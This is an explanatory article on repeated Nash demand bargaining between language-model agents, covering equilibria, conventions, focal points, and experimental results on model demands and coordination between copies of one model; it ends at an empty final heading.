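# Repeated bargaining between language-model agents and the conventions they reach

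## The demand game, its many equilibria and how a language model plays it

In experiments on repeated bargaining between language-model agents, the same two AI systems divide a prize, see the result, and then divide another prize of the same kind, often ten or more times in a row. A language model is a program that continues text. It acts as an agent when other software turns its replies into moves, such as an offer or a purchase. Companies have begun to let such agents shop and negotiate for people, so agents may soon bargain with each other. Researchers mostly study these encounters with games from economics, because the rules of a game specify what each side may do and what it receives from each outcome.

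Two agents in such a game may settle on a stable split, equal or unequal. One may demand more while the other gives way. They may also make incompatible demands round after round and miss out on a prize they could have shared.

### One round of the demand game

The plainest of these games goes back to John Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) and carries his name. In the Nash demand game two players, A and B, face a prize of, say, 100 tokens. Each names a demand without seeing the other's. Call the demands x and y:

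- if x + y ≤ 100, A receives x and B receives y;
- if x + y > 100, both receive nothing.

Tokens that neither player asked for go to waste. The demand ratio is the share of the prize that a player asks for, so a demand for 60 of 100 tokens is a demand ratio of 0.60.

Weisbuch (2018), in *Persistence of discrimination*, works with a cut-down version that has only three possible demands and fits in a small table. On a scale of 100, the player on the left receives:

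| Own demand | Partner demands 30 | Partner demands 50 | Partner demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Asking for 30 is safe and poor, while asking for 70 pays only against a partner who asks for 30.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the full game, if B demands 40, A's best reply is 60. Demanding 61 would bring the total to 101 and leave A with nothing, and demanding 59 would give up a token. By the same reasoning, 40 is B's best reply to 60, so the pair is an equilibrium. The same holds for every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100, whether 50 and 50 or 99 and 1, and with whole tokens there are 101 such pairs. A pair that adds up to less than 100 is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain by asking for more.

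Pairs of demands that add up to more than 100 are usually not equilibria, since at 70 and 60 either player would gain by dropping to a demand that fits. The one exception is when both demand 100. Each gets nothing, and neither can do better alone, because the only demand compatible with the other's 100 is zero. This equilibrium is weak, meaning that a player can leave it without losing anything. A split such as 60 and 40 is strict, meaning that a player who changes their demand alone gets less. In *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game*, Guy, Homolová and Gaj (2022) allow no demand below 1 and none above one less than the prize. With a prize of 100, it is then no longer an equilibrium for both players to demand the maximum, because a player facing a demand of 99 can always get 1.

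Players can also randomise. Suppose each demands 30 tokens with probability 3/7 and 70 with probability 4/7. A demand of 30 always earns 30, and a demand of 70 earns 70 × 3/7 = 30 on average, so neither player has a reason to change. In this equilibrium, both players demand 70 in about a third of rounds (16 out of 49), and each averages 30 tokens, where an even split would give 50. Those rounds end in an impasse, which means the players fail to agree although an agreement would have left both better off. Frequent impasse therefore does not by itself prove that a player has reasoned badly.

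### What repetition adds

A round is one complete play of the game. When the same two players play ten rounds and see each other's past demands, each demand affects both how many tokens a player can get in that round and what the partner expects next.

Suppose two players, A and B, have settled on 50 each, and A starts demanding 70 with ten rounds to go. Both get nothing as long as B still demands 50. If B drops to 30 after two rounds of deadlock, A ends with 8 × 70 = 560 tokens, more than the 500 it would have received from the even split. If B drops to 30 after three rounds, A ends with only 490. B gets 300 over the ten rounds by giving in at once, but 350 by holding at 50 for three rounds if A then backs down. Both can therefore have good reason to hold out, and the rules don't specify who should yield.

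Players can also take turns, with A demanding 70 in odd rounds and B demanding 70 in even ones, so that each averages 50. *Learning Bargaining Conventions* (Vanderschraaf, 2018) treats this kind of alternation as a correlated equilibrium, in which both players base their moves on a shared signal. Here the signal can be the round number.

Threats widen the range further. Suppose both players ask for only 30 tokens in the first round, which leaves 40 unclaimed. Either could gain those 40 by asking for 70. But if both expect that whoever does so will receive 1 token instead of 50 in a later round, asking for 70 gains 40 tokens and loses 49, so both keep asking for 30. The threat is believable because the punishing split, 99 and 1, is itself an equilibrium of a single round. Once both players expect it, neither can gain by asking for a different amount.

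The general result is the folk theorem: players who meet often enough and care enough about later rounds can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player at least what the partner cannot take away. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, covered players who value later rounds less than earlier ones. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a version for a finite but large enough number of rounds, under weak conditions. In the demand game, one player can hold the other to zero by demanding everything, so the theorem excludes almost no feasible payoffs. Average takings of 50 and 50, 90 and 10, or even 20 and 20 can all occur in equilibrium.

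Readers who know the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, may expect a fixed number of rounds to undermine this. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), both players get 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the lone cooperator 0. In the last round of a ten-round game, defecting earns more points whatever the partner does. Both players can foresee this, so nothing they do in round nine can influence round ten, and they should defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning, known as backward induction, applies to every earlier round.

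Backward induction fails at the first step in the demand game because the last round has more than one equilibrium. A player who has been getting 60 and expects the other to demand 40 does best to demand 60 again in round ten, and the same reasoning supports an even split if the players have been getting 50 each. Backward induction therefore doesn't pick out one split or give players a reason to abandon the split they have been using.

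If anything, an established division is safer near the end of the game. A's demand of 70 lost it 50 tokens in each round of deadlock and gained it 20 extra in each round after B gave way. With three rounds left, the same demand would leave A worse off even if B yielded after one, since 0 + 70 + 70 = 140, less than the 150 from keeping the equal split. A greedy demand in the last round therefore lowers a player's payoff, at least against a partner who keeps to the old split, whereas defecting in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma raises it. So a model's late defections in the prisoner's dilemma are poor evidence about its late demands in the demand game.

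### Conventions and the pull of equal halves

Because the game has many equilibria, something besides the payoffs must determine which one two players reach. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, describes a convention as behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing", or more formally, an equilibrium that everyone expects in an interaction that has several. The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 analysis is the starting point of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), also required that a different regularity could have served the same purpose. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would also work. Eating and sleeping are regular too, but they are not conventions because they have no such alternative.

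In repeated bargaining, a convention is a pattern of demands that repeats because each side expects it and does best by keeping to it. The two sides may demand 50 each in every round, demand 60 and 40, or take turns demanding 70. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, require a convention to be a strict equilibrium, which excludes the case where both sides demand everything.

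A convention depends on what each player expects the other to do, which is easy to overlook in an experiment. Two models that always ask for 50, whatever their partner does, will split the prize evenly in every round without either adjusting to the other. To test whether a split is a convention, an experimenter has to change the partner's behaviour, or the record of it, and see whether the model's demand changes.

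Stability alone does not show that a state is an equilibrium. The simulated agents in Weisbuch's model learn only from the profits of their own past moves, and under some starting conditions they all settle on demanding 30. This state lasts even though it wastes 40 tokens in every round, and it is not an equilibrium because any agent that demanded 70 would get it.

Equal halves have a special standing among the possible conventions. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of why in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960 (Schelling, 1980). He put the demand game for $100 to an informal sample of 40 people; 36 of them claimed $50, and two others claimed $49 and $49.99. He explained such results by focal points, features of a situation that stand out enough for each player to expect the other to expect them. A player who retreats from 60 per cent to 50 can refuse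 to go lower, but one who retreats to 49 has no obvious place to stop, and the other side will expect further concessions.

Schelling denied that fairness explains this. He argued that an equal split looks fair only because the players know nothing that would make it unfair. His variants support this, though the samples are tiny. When two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a tax of $25 without talking, most chose $10 and $15, in line with income, although the problem has the same logic as dividing a prize. When Schelling added family sizes and spending habits to the question, most respondents split the tax equally. In another variant, a finder and an owner had to divide $16 after a mediator had suggested $5 and $11, and all 15 respondents followed the suggestion. A few words of context can shift the focal point, which matters when the players are models that read the whole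 situation from a text.

Schelling's players could not talk, but people still seem drawn to equal divisions when they can. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014) had people negotiate against a deadline over valuable objects laid out in space, sometimes in a layout that suggested an unequal or inefficient division. The players tended strongly towards efficient divisions with as little inequality as possible. The economist Rasmusen offers an explanation that doesn't rely on focal points, in which the player with the bigger share has less reason to be tough because they lose more if talks break down.

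A separate line of theory concerns which conventions survive when many people bargain over a long time, learn from precedent and sometimes make mistakes. Young (1998), in *Conventional Contracts*, found that this process tends to select terms that are efficient and fairly equal. Hwang and Rey-Bellet derive the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. For players who simply value tokens, that is the even split, since 50 × 50 is 2,500 and 60 × 40 is 2,400. The solution can be unequal when the two sides value the prize differently, but Hwang and Rey-Bellet get a more equal result if people deviate only in directions that would benefit them.

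Unequal conventions can still take hold. Weisbuch started from an older simulation by Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Young, in which agents remembered perhaps ten past demands and usually chose the best reply to them. After the modellers gave the agents arbitrary colour tags, agents of one colour could end up always demanding 70 from agents of the other, who always demanded 30. The tags did not affect the payoffs and only gave the agents something to base their expectations on, much as a model's name or role might.

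The results on equality concern large populations that play for a very long time, with random errors occasionally upsetting an established custom. Ten rounds between two partners is too short for that process. Vanderschraaf's simulations are closer to this case, and in them agents with a simple rule for learning from experience could reach different conventions in the same bargaining problem. On this view, equal shares are a likely outcome for two models, but an accident in the first few rounds could still lead them to a different split.

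### Other bargaining games, and the difference between rounds and turns

Experimenters use three other bargaining games with language models. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of, for example, 100 tokens, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about tokens should accept a single token, so theory predicts an offer of 1, but people typically offer 40 to 50. In the repeated version, a responder has a reason to refuse besides spite, because giving up the offered tokens now may bring a better offer in the next round.

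In the game of alternating offers, the players take turns proposing a split, and the prize shrinks with each refusal. If 100 tokens lose a tenth of their value each time and there are at most five offers, A makes the first, third and fifth. At the fifth offer, 65.6 tokens remain and A can claim practically all of them. B must therefore offer A 65.6 of the 72.9 tokens left at the fourth. Working back to the start in the same way, A gets about 84 of the original 100 tokens, and the players agree on the first offer. A's advantage comes from the order of play and the shrinking prize, whereas in the demand game both players are in the same position.

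Price haggling adds private information. The buyer has a highest acceptable price and the seller a lowest one, and neither knows the other's limit. If the buyer would pay up to 80 and the seller would accept as little as 50, an agreement creates a total gain, or surplus, of 30. A price of 60 gives 20 of it to the buyer and 10 to the seller. If the buyer would pay only up to 50 and the seller would accept no less than 80, there is no surplus and walking away is the right result. An experimenter therefore has to know both limits before counting a failed negotiation as an impasse.

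Haggling and alternating offers take place in turns, each of which is one message or offer within a single negotiation. A buyer and seller who exchange eight offers over one car have played one round with eight turns. They are in a repeated game only if they trade again and remember how the last round went. The literature does not always use the terms this way. In Affonso's alternating-offers game, for example, the five "rounds" are successive offers in one negotiation. The distinction affects what an experiment can prove, because a concession during haggling responds to an offer that the other side may still improve, whereas a lower demand in a later round responds to a result that is already final.

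### How a language model plays

A language model acts only when a program sends it a text, called the prompt. The program does this in each round and reads the model's move from the reply. Affonso builds the prompt from three blocks, following an earlier design by Akata and colleagues. The first gives the rules: the moves allowed, the payoff for each outcome, and the number of rounds. The second is the conversation history, a round-by-round account of earlier moves and payoffs. The third is a question about which move the model will make in the current round.

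In each round of the demand game, the program sends both models the same rules and the history so far, which is empty in round one. Each model replies with a number, its demand, without seeing the other's reply, so the demands are simultaneous. The program then adds up the demands, works out the payoffs, and adds both demands and both payoffs to the history, which makes the next round's prompt longer.

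A model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, stay the same between rounds. Researchers update them from the games only in self-play training. The history in the prompt is therefore the model's only memory of its partner. Without it, the model plays every round as if it were the first, and if the experimenter alters it, the model plays as if it had faced a different partner. The model also loses its plans unless the history includes them. Suppose it reasons in round three that it will demand 70 twice and then return to 50. If its prompt for round four shows only the demand of 70, it has to work out the rest again.

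Guy and colleagues designed a bargaining agent that plays a demand game with a known number of rounds and no talk. The agent keeps a running count of how its opponent has responded in each situation and uses it to calculate the chance of every possible next demand. A language model, by contrast, reads the history and may or may not do something equivalent. Experiments can test this, but their results apply only to the form of history that the models received.

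Replies also vary by chance. Affonso sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to 1.0, so the same prompt can yield different demands. Experimenters therefore play the same pairing several times, five in most of Affonso's design.

### What the experiments measure

Studies of these games often report four measures. The agreement rate is the proportion of rounds, or of negotiations, that end in a deal. The demand ratio describes what a player asks for. A player's share is what it receives, as a fraction of the prize or the surplus. Efficiency is what the two players receive together, divided by the most they could have received. In the ultimatum game, researchers report the proportion of the prize that the proposer offers and the proportion of offers that the responder rejects.

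These numbers can come apart, as some invented ten-round games show:

| Demands | Mean demand ratio | Agreement rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always ask for 50 | 0.50 each | 100% | 100% |
| One asks for 70 and the other for 30, swapping every round | 0.50 each | 100% | 100% |
| Both ask for 70 in odd rounds and 30 in even rounds | 0.50 each | 50% | 30% |
| Both always ask for 40 | 0.40 each | 100% | 80% |
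| A always asks for 60, B for 50 | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0% | 0% |

For bargaining games, Affonso records the demand ratio and how much a player's demands vary within a game. The second and third rows have the same values for both measures, although one shows perfect turn-taking and the other shows a failure to coordinate that lowers payoffs. Distinguishing them requires comparing the two players' demands in each round.

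Average shares also need careful reading, because some include failed rounds and others leave them out. If a player demands 70 of the 100 tokens in each of ten rounds and its partner gives way in five, the player takes 70 per cent of the prizes the two divide. Over all ten rounds, it collects 350 of the 1,000 tokens, or 35 per cent. Two players who each demanded half in every round would have collected 500 each.

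## Opening demands and the splits that copies of one model settle on

In the first round there is no history, so a model can base its demand only on the rules in the prompt and its training. Each model has to predict what the other will demand. A higher demand brings a bigger share if the two demands are compatible, but makes it less likely that they will be.

### The price of a cautious opening

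Suppose A expects B to ask for 50 tokens with probability p and for 60 otherwise. If A asks for 40, the demands fit in both cases and A always gets 40. If A asks for 50, it gets 50 when B asks for 50 and nothing when B asks for 60, for an average of 50p. Asking for 50 is therefore better only when p exceeds 0.8. The threshold is high because, compared with asking for 40, A gains only 10 tokens if B asks for 50 but loses 40 if B asks for 60. A has no reason to ask for an amount between 40 and 50. If it asked for 45, for example, it would still get nothing when B asks for 60, and it would get 5 fewer tokens when B asks for 50.

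Some models give roughly this reason for their openings. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models divide a dollar five times and give a reason with each demand. In the printed game, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium opened with 40 cents. Its written reason was that demanding the whole dollar could leave both players with nothing, so it would leave room for the other. Its partner, Google's small Gemma 3 1B, demanded 50 cents, leaving 10 cents unclaimed. Phi's reason fits the calculation, though it doesn't prove what produced the number.

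Repetition changes the calculation if the partner learns from the opening. Suppose there are ten rounds, B starts at either 50 or 60, and from round two A asks for whatever B's last demand would have left. A's total over the ten rounds is then:

| B's first demand | A opens with 50 | A opens with 40, B repeats its demand | A opens with 40, B asks for 60 from round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 490 | 360 |
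| 60 | 360 | 400 | 400 |

If B ignores A's opening, the threshold stays at 0.8, because A learns B's demand either way. If B takes an opening of 40 as a sign that A will settle for 40, A earns an average of 400 − 40p over the ten rounds by opening with 40, and 360 + 140p by opening with 50. Opening with 50 is then better when p exceeds 2/9, or about 0.22. In that case, for p between 2/9 and 0.8, A does better to open with 50 in a ten-round game, even though 40 is the better demand in a single round.

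### Why one half, and why copies are a special case

A model also needs some basis for its guess about the partner. Schelling's answer was the focal point, which *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) formalises. A salience function gives every equilibrium a score of zero or more, and the focal equilibrium is the one with the highest score. Ties need a further rule, and earlier research on people suggests several, such as choosing the unique, central or extreme option. In the demand game, 101 splits use up the prize, and 50 and 50 is both the only equal one and the middle one. There are two extremes, 100 and 0 or 0 and 100, so choosing the extreme would still leave open who gets everything.

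Two players can be sure of finding the same focal point only under strong assumptions, including that they agree on how salient each option is and break ties in the same way. Copies of one model come close to meeting these assumptions because they have the same weights, but two different models might not.

Copies have a further reason to open at half. If their prompts are identical, each copy has the same probability of naming any given number, so only chance can make their demands differ. Suppose a model asks for 60 with probability q and for 40 otherwise. Two copies then reach a 60–40 split with probability 2q(1 − q), which is never more than one half. At q = 1/2, the demands exceed the prize in a quarter of openings and leave 20 tokens unclaimed in another quarter. If both always ask for 50, they divide the whole prize every time. An unequal convention between copies must therefore start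 from a chance difference in an early round or from something in the prompt that distinguishes the players, such as a name.

Whether a model knows that it faces a copy may also matter. Two identical demands are compatible only up to 50 each, so a player who expects its partner to give the same answer should ask for 50. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), the experimenters told each of thirteen models that its counterparts were running the same model, then had them play single-round games without messages. In the two-player games, two of the models consistently did better than the Nash equilibrium, while most of the open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) made only partial gains that depended heavily on the game. These were matrix games with two to ten actions, so they show at most how a model might handle an opening. The repeated demand experiments don't give models this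 information about their partners; Potter and colleagues' prompt mentions only "another one", even when the partner is a copy.

### What the prompt contributes

Asking for too much is risky because of the payoff rule, and a small change to the rule removes the risk. In the Nash demand game, two players who each demand 60 of 100 tokens get nothing. In a repeated division game from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), two agents divide 10 hats, 10 books and 10 balls in every round, and if their claims on an item exceed the supply, they receive it in proportion to what they claimed. Under that rule, the two demands for 60 tokens would give each player 50. Claiming everything is the best reply to any claim by the other agent, so a high opening demand in this game doesn't show boldness.

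An even split can be wasteful. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing ten hats and ten books. A hat is worth 18 points to Alice and 3 to Bob, and a book is worth 3 to Alice and 18 to Bob. If both claim everything, each ends up with five hats and five books, worth 105 points. If Alice took all the hats and Bob all the books, each would get 180.

It also matters whether the prompt says the game will repeat. Affonso's prompt states that both players will play ten rounds with the same partner. Potter and colleagues' opening prompt gives only the rules for one dollar, and the models get no indication of further rounds until after the first result. Their opening demands are effectively demands in a one-round game, where there is no reason to consider precedent.

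Prompts also differ in the goal they set. Potter and colleagues instruct each model to maximise the money it receives. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, instruct each model to maximise its own gain without pushing the total above the prize. Including this limit in each player's goal should favour caution.

### Demands across 25 models

The broadest evidence on repeated demands comes from Affonso, who tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. One was the demand game, played over 100 tokens for ten rounds with the full history in view. Sixteen models, mostly the cheaper ones, played each other and copies of themselves, five times per pairing. The plan therefore provides for 680 demand games between models, 600 between different models and 80 between copies. The other nine were frontier models, the most capable that their developers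 offered, and they played only against programs with fixed strategies, once against each.

Anthropic's Claude models asked for 32 to 41 per cent of the prize on average. OpenAI's newest models asked for more, though Affonso gives no figure for them. In cross-play, average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent. The highest average is barely above half, so as a group these models tended to ask for too little.

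Affonso also compared demands with how often each model cooperated in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Among the sixteen models that played each other, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, a 38-fold difference, while the highest demand ratio was only about 1.6 times the lowest. Affonso concludes that willingness to cooperate and aggressiveness in bargaining are separate traits, and that a model that cooperates 70 per cent of the time does not demand less.

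The narrow range of demands suggests that cooperation is a poor guide to bargaining. The claim about models that cooperate 70 per cent of the time is weaker, because the only models near that level were Anthropic's frontier models, which took no part in cross-play. The comparison between developers is slight evidence that more cooperative models demand less, since Anthropic's models cooperated more on average than OpenAI's and asked for less than OpenAI's newest models. Affonso does not report the correlation between cooperation and demands, which would settle the matter.

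These figures also don't isolate the models' opening demands, because a demand ratio averages all ten rounds. A model that demands 60 in the first two rounds, collides both times, and then demands 35 in the other eight has the same ratio, 0.40, as one that demands 40 throughout. Affonso's measure of how much demands vary within a game would help distinguish the two, but the paper gives no values for the demand game. Its tables report cooperation by round, but not demands.

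Against a program that asks for 60 in every round, the best possible reply is 40. A low average from a frontier model that met only fixed opponents could therefore reflect good adjustment to a greedy partner. Affonso doesn't specify how much those programs asked for in the demand game, so Claude's low figures alone aren't enough to show that it is timid.

### The tokens nobody claims

When both players make low demands, part of the prize goes unclaimed. Two players who ask for 36 each will always agree, but they will leave 28 of the 100 tokens. Over ten rounds each collects 360 tokens, compared with 500 from an even split of the whole prize. At the ends of the Anthropic range, two players asking for 32 each would leave 36 tokens, and two asking for 41 each would leave 18.

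The loss can't be smaller than this, however the demands vary from round to round, because no player receives more than it asks for. If two players ask for 36 each on average, they receive at most 72 between them, and less if their demands collide. Suppose each asks for 60 in 40 per cent of rounds and for 20 in the rest, independently of the other. The average demand is still 36, but the demands collide in the 16 per cent of rounds when both ask for 60, so the players receive an average of 52.8 tokens per round between them.

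The agreement rate does not show how many tokens a pair collects. The cautious pair agrees 100 per cent of the time and collects 720 tokens in total. Two players who ask for 50 each in eight rounds and make incompatible demands in the other two agree only 80 per cent of the time but collect 800. An experimenter who ranked the pairs by agreement rate would wrongly put the cautious pair first.

Being this cautious also makes sense only if the model expects its partner to demand a lot. A demand for 36 earns more on average than a demand for 50 only if the partner asks for more than half at least 28 per cent of the time. Affonso reports no average demand above 0.51 in cross-play. Against a partner who never went above 51, a demand for 49 would always succeed and earn 13 tokens more than a demand for 36. Demands may have been much higher in individual rounds, so the comparison isn't conclusive,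 but a model would need evidence of such rounds to justify asking for only 36.

### Do copies reach an exact division?

The clearest account of how copies play over many rounds comes from a larger and older version of the game. Huang and colleagues had ten copies of the same model divide 100 gold pieces over 20 rounds, with the same payoff rule as for two players. After each round, a player sees its own bid, the total and what it received. An equal division gives each player 10, but if each asks for 11, the total is 110 and they all receive nothing.

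Copies of GPT-3.5 opened by demanding equal shares but did not keep to them. Throughout the game, they raised their demands too far after a round that earned something and retreated to safer bids after a round that earned nothing. The feedback included the total, which was enough to work out that an exact division leaves nothing more to claim.

Huang and colleagues note that the total of the bids averaged about 100, but players can lose most of the gold even with that average. If the total alternated between 130 and 70, for example, the rounds at 130 would pay nothing, and the players would collect only 35 per cent of the gold.

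To compare models, Huang and colleagues took the average distance between the total and 100 and subtracted it from 100, with zero as the lowest possible score. The scores convert back into distances:

| Model, playing with nine copies of itself | Score | Average distance of the total from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.9 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.8 | 6.2 |
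| Qwen2 72B | 91.9 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-3.5 (0125) | 68.6 | 31.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.4 | 43.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.2 | 98.8 or more |

Copies of the stronger models made bids that added up to almost exactly the full prize, and within the Llama 3.1 family the larger models came closer. But the score treats overshooting and undershooting alike, even though players receive nothing if their bids exceed the prize and receive what they bid otherwise. Ten players whose bids always added up to 101 would score 99 and earn nothing, while ten whose bids always added up to 80 would score 80 and take home 80 per cent of the gold. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 98.1 therefore shows that its copies' bids added up to close to the full prize, but not how often they were paid.

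In the same experiments, GPT-3.5's score varied with the wording of the rules. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the prompt four times and checked by hand that the rules had stayed the same. GPT-3.5 scored 68.1 with the original prompt and between 75.8 and 91.4 with the new versions. Five repeated runs with the original scored between 66.0 and 72.6, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 had little effect. Asking the model to think step by step raised its score to 83.4, and assigning it the role of a selfish, greedy assistant lowered it to 49.7.

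One rewording improved the score more than step-by-step reasoning did. Llama 3.1 70B's scores varied less, from 84.1 to 95.1 across the five prompts. These scores cover all 20 rounds, so they don't isolate the effect on the opening. Still, they suggest that a small difference in demands between two experiments with differently worded rules may come from the wording rather than the models.

It is still unknown how quickly two copies of a current model reach an exactly even split. Potter and colleagues included identical pairs among their 276 pairings of 23 open-weight models, but they measured outcomes by each player's total earnings after five rounds. A total below $2.50 could therefore mean that the player's demands clashed with its partner's, that it left money unclaimed or that it accepted a smaller share. Affonso's public dataset contains the choices from every round, including games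 between copies of the sixteen cheaper models, so it could be used to answer the question for those models.

Players also have to coordinate on how to claim what was left over. After two demands of 36, each player can see from the history that 28 tokens went to waste. If each tries to take all 28, their demands rise to 64 and together exceed the limit. A simple solution is for each to add half of what was left, in this case 14, which brings both to 50. This rule turns any pair of demands that total less than the limit into an exact division in a single round.

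Phi-3-medium's second demand happened to fit this rule. The opening demands of 40 and 50 cents had left 10 unclaimed, so it asked for 45, explaining that it should raise its demand slightly. Had Gemma asked for 55, they would have divided the dollar exactly, but it asked for 75 and both got nothing. Two copies of one model that have just made the same demand are more likely to avoid this, because their histories mirror each other and they are likely to raise their demands by similar amounts. Their new demands will not exceed the dollar as long as neither copy adds more than half of what was left.

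## How the record of earlier rounds changes the next demand

From the second round on, a model can also base its demand on the record of earlier demands and payoffs. It can forecast its partner's next demand and choose the best reply, or it can follow a simpler rule that involves no forecast.

### Simple rules for the next demand

Suppose A opens by asking for 40 of 100 tokens and B asks for 50. Both then use the same rule, which might be one of these:

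- repeat the last demand that paid;
- match what the partner just asked for;
- claim the leftover, meaning whatever the partner's last demand would have left;
- retreat after a collision, for example by dropping 10 tokens after a round that paid nothing and adding 5 after one that paid.

The last row of the table shows the rule from the end of the previous section, under which each player adds half of the unclaimed tokens. Each cell gives A's demand and then B's, and an asterisk marks a round in which neither player gets any tokens.

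| Rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat what paid | 40, 50 | 40, 50 | 40, 50 | 40, 50 | 40, 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Match the partner | 40, 50 | 50, 40 | 40, 50 | 50, 40 | 40, 50 | 220 | 230 |
| Claim the leftover | 40, 50 | 50, 60* | 40, 50 | 50, 60* | 40, 50 | 120 | 150 |
| Retreat after a collision | 40, 50 | 45, 55 | 50, 60* | 40, 50 | 45, 55 | 170 | 210 |
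| Add half of the leftover | 40, 50 | 45, 55 | 45, 55 | 45, 55 | 45, 55 | 220 | 270 |

Claiming the leftover is the best reply to a partner who repeats its demand, but it does worst here because both players do it at once. If B had stayed at 50, A would have collected 240 tokens with this rule. Copies of one model are especially prone to this problem, since they probably share both a rule and an opening.

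Matching never changes the total. Openings of 40 and 50 waste 10 tokens in every round, and openings of 60 and 50 collide in every round. Retreating reaches an exact split in round two but then overshoots it, much as GPT-3.5 did in Huang and colleagues' ten-player game. Adding half of the leftover reaches an exact split and stays there, but it keeps the 10-token gap between the openings, so a small difference in round one, perhaps due to chance, becomes an unequal convention.

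An experimenter can tell which rule a model follows only if the model's partner demands something other than half. If the partner asks for 50 out of 100, a model that matches the demand and a model that claims the leftover will both ask for 50. If the partner asks for 60, the first will ask for 60 and the second for 40.

### A dollar divided twice

Models do not always adjust their demands in an orderly way after earlier rounds. In a game that Potter and colleagues print in an appendix, Phi-3-medium raised its demand from 40 cents to 45 in the second round and Gemma 3 1B raised its from 50 to 75, so neither received anything.

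None of the rules above produces Gemma's demand of 75 cents. Gemma would have asked for 40 cents to match Phi's demand, or 60 to claim what Phi left. Each player was supposed to explain its decision in a sentence, but Gemma wrote only "I'll demand $0.75."

This matters for the partner too, because after each round the program shows each player the text of the other's decision, including any reasons. A player could use that text to announce a plan for later rounds, but Gemma's text gave Phi nothing beyond the number. Phi's own comments also stay in its conversation, so it does not have to work out its earlier reasoning again.

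After the collision, Phi wrote that it should reassess its strategy. Its next demand would depend on which rule it followed: back to 40 cents if it repeats the demand that paid, down to 25 if it claims what Gemma's demand leaves over, down to 35 if it retreats by ten cents, or up to 75 if it matches Gemma. The third round could have helped show which rule Phi was following, but the printed example ends after two of the five rounds. The example also involves two fairly weak models, so it illustrates a failure without showing how common that failure is.

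A second example from the same appendix shows two models overcorrecting at once. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B played a public goods game, in which each decides how much of $100 to put into a pot that grows by 30 per cent before they share it equally. Llama put in $50 and Gemma $20. Llama then predicted that Gemma would contribute about $20 again and cut its own contribution to $25, while Gemma interpreted Llama's $50 as a sign of goodwill and raised its own to $45. Because each moved towards the other's previous contribution, Gemma became the larger contributor and the total stayed at $70.

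### When learning leads to an equilibrium

Kang (2026) proved in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that, under certain conditions, two language-model agents that keep adjusting to each other will eventually settle into stable play without further training.

Kang's agent uses the record to form beliefs about the partner's strategy, meaning a rule that gives a move, or the odds of each move, for every possible history. The agent draws one candidate strategy at random, with probability equal to its belief in that candidate, then picks the plan for all later rounds that does best against it. Kang chose this design because language models sample their replies and don't reliably pick the action with the highest expected payoff.

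Once the record has made the agent fairly sure, sampling lowers its expected payoff only slightly. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the expected loss, judged by the agent's own beliefs, is at most the probability that two independent draws from those beliefs would produce different strategies. If the agent puts 90 per cent on one strategy and 10 per cent on another, this limit is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. At 99 per cent and 1 per cent, it is about 0.02.

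The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The game has no known last round, players discount later payoffs, and everyone sees all past moves.
- No agent's beliefs give zero probability to something that can actually happen. Economists call this a grain of truth.
- Each agent's plan eventually comes close to the best one, given its forecasts. For the sampling agent, Kang derives this by assuming a finite list of candidates that includes the partner's true strategy, and a record that eventually rules out any candidate that would call for a different plan. The agent must also carry out the plan it selects.
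- For at least one player, committing to the best single action, with the partner then replying in its own interest, pays at least as much as the partner could hold that player to.

The demand game meets the last condition. A player who always asks for 99 tokens can expect to get them, because the partner's best reply is to ask for 1, whereas a partner who demands everything can leave the player with nothing.

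Given these assumptions, the proof has three steps. First, the agents' forecasts become accurate for the history that actually unfolds, though perhaps not for histories that never occur. Second, their plans are then nearly best replies to what the partner will actually do. Third, from some round onwards, their play is therefore arbitrarily close to an equilibrium of the remaining game. The partner can keep learning throughout. If B claims the leftover, its demands change every round, but A only has to learn the rule that produces them, which stays the same.

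The theorem predicts little about bargaining, because almost any division can be an equilibrium of the repeated demand game and the theorem does not select one. It even allows both players to demand everything forever. It also sets no deadline, so it cannot be used to predict what will happen within ten rounds.

### Why predicting the next move is not enough

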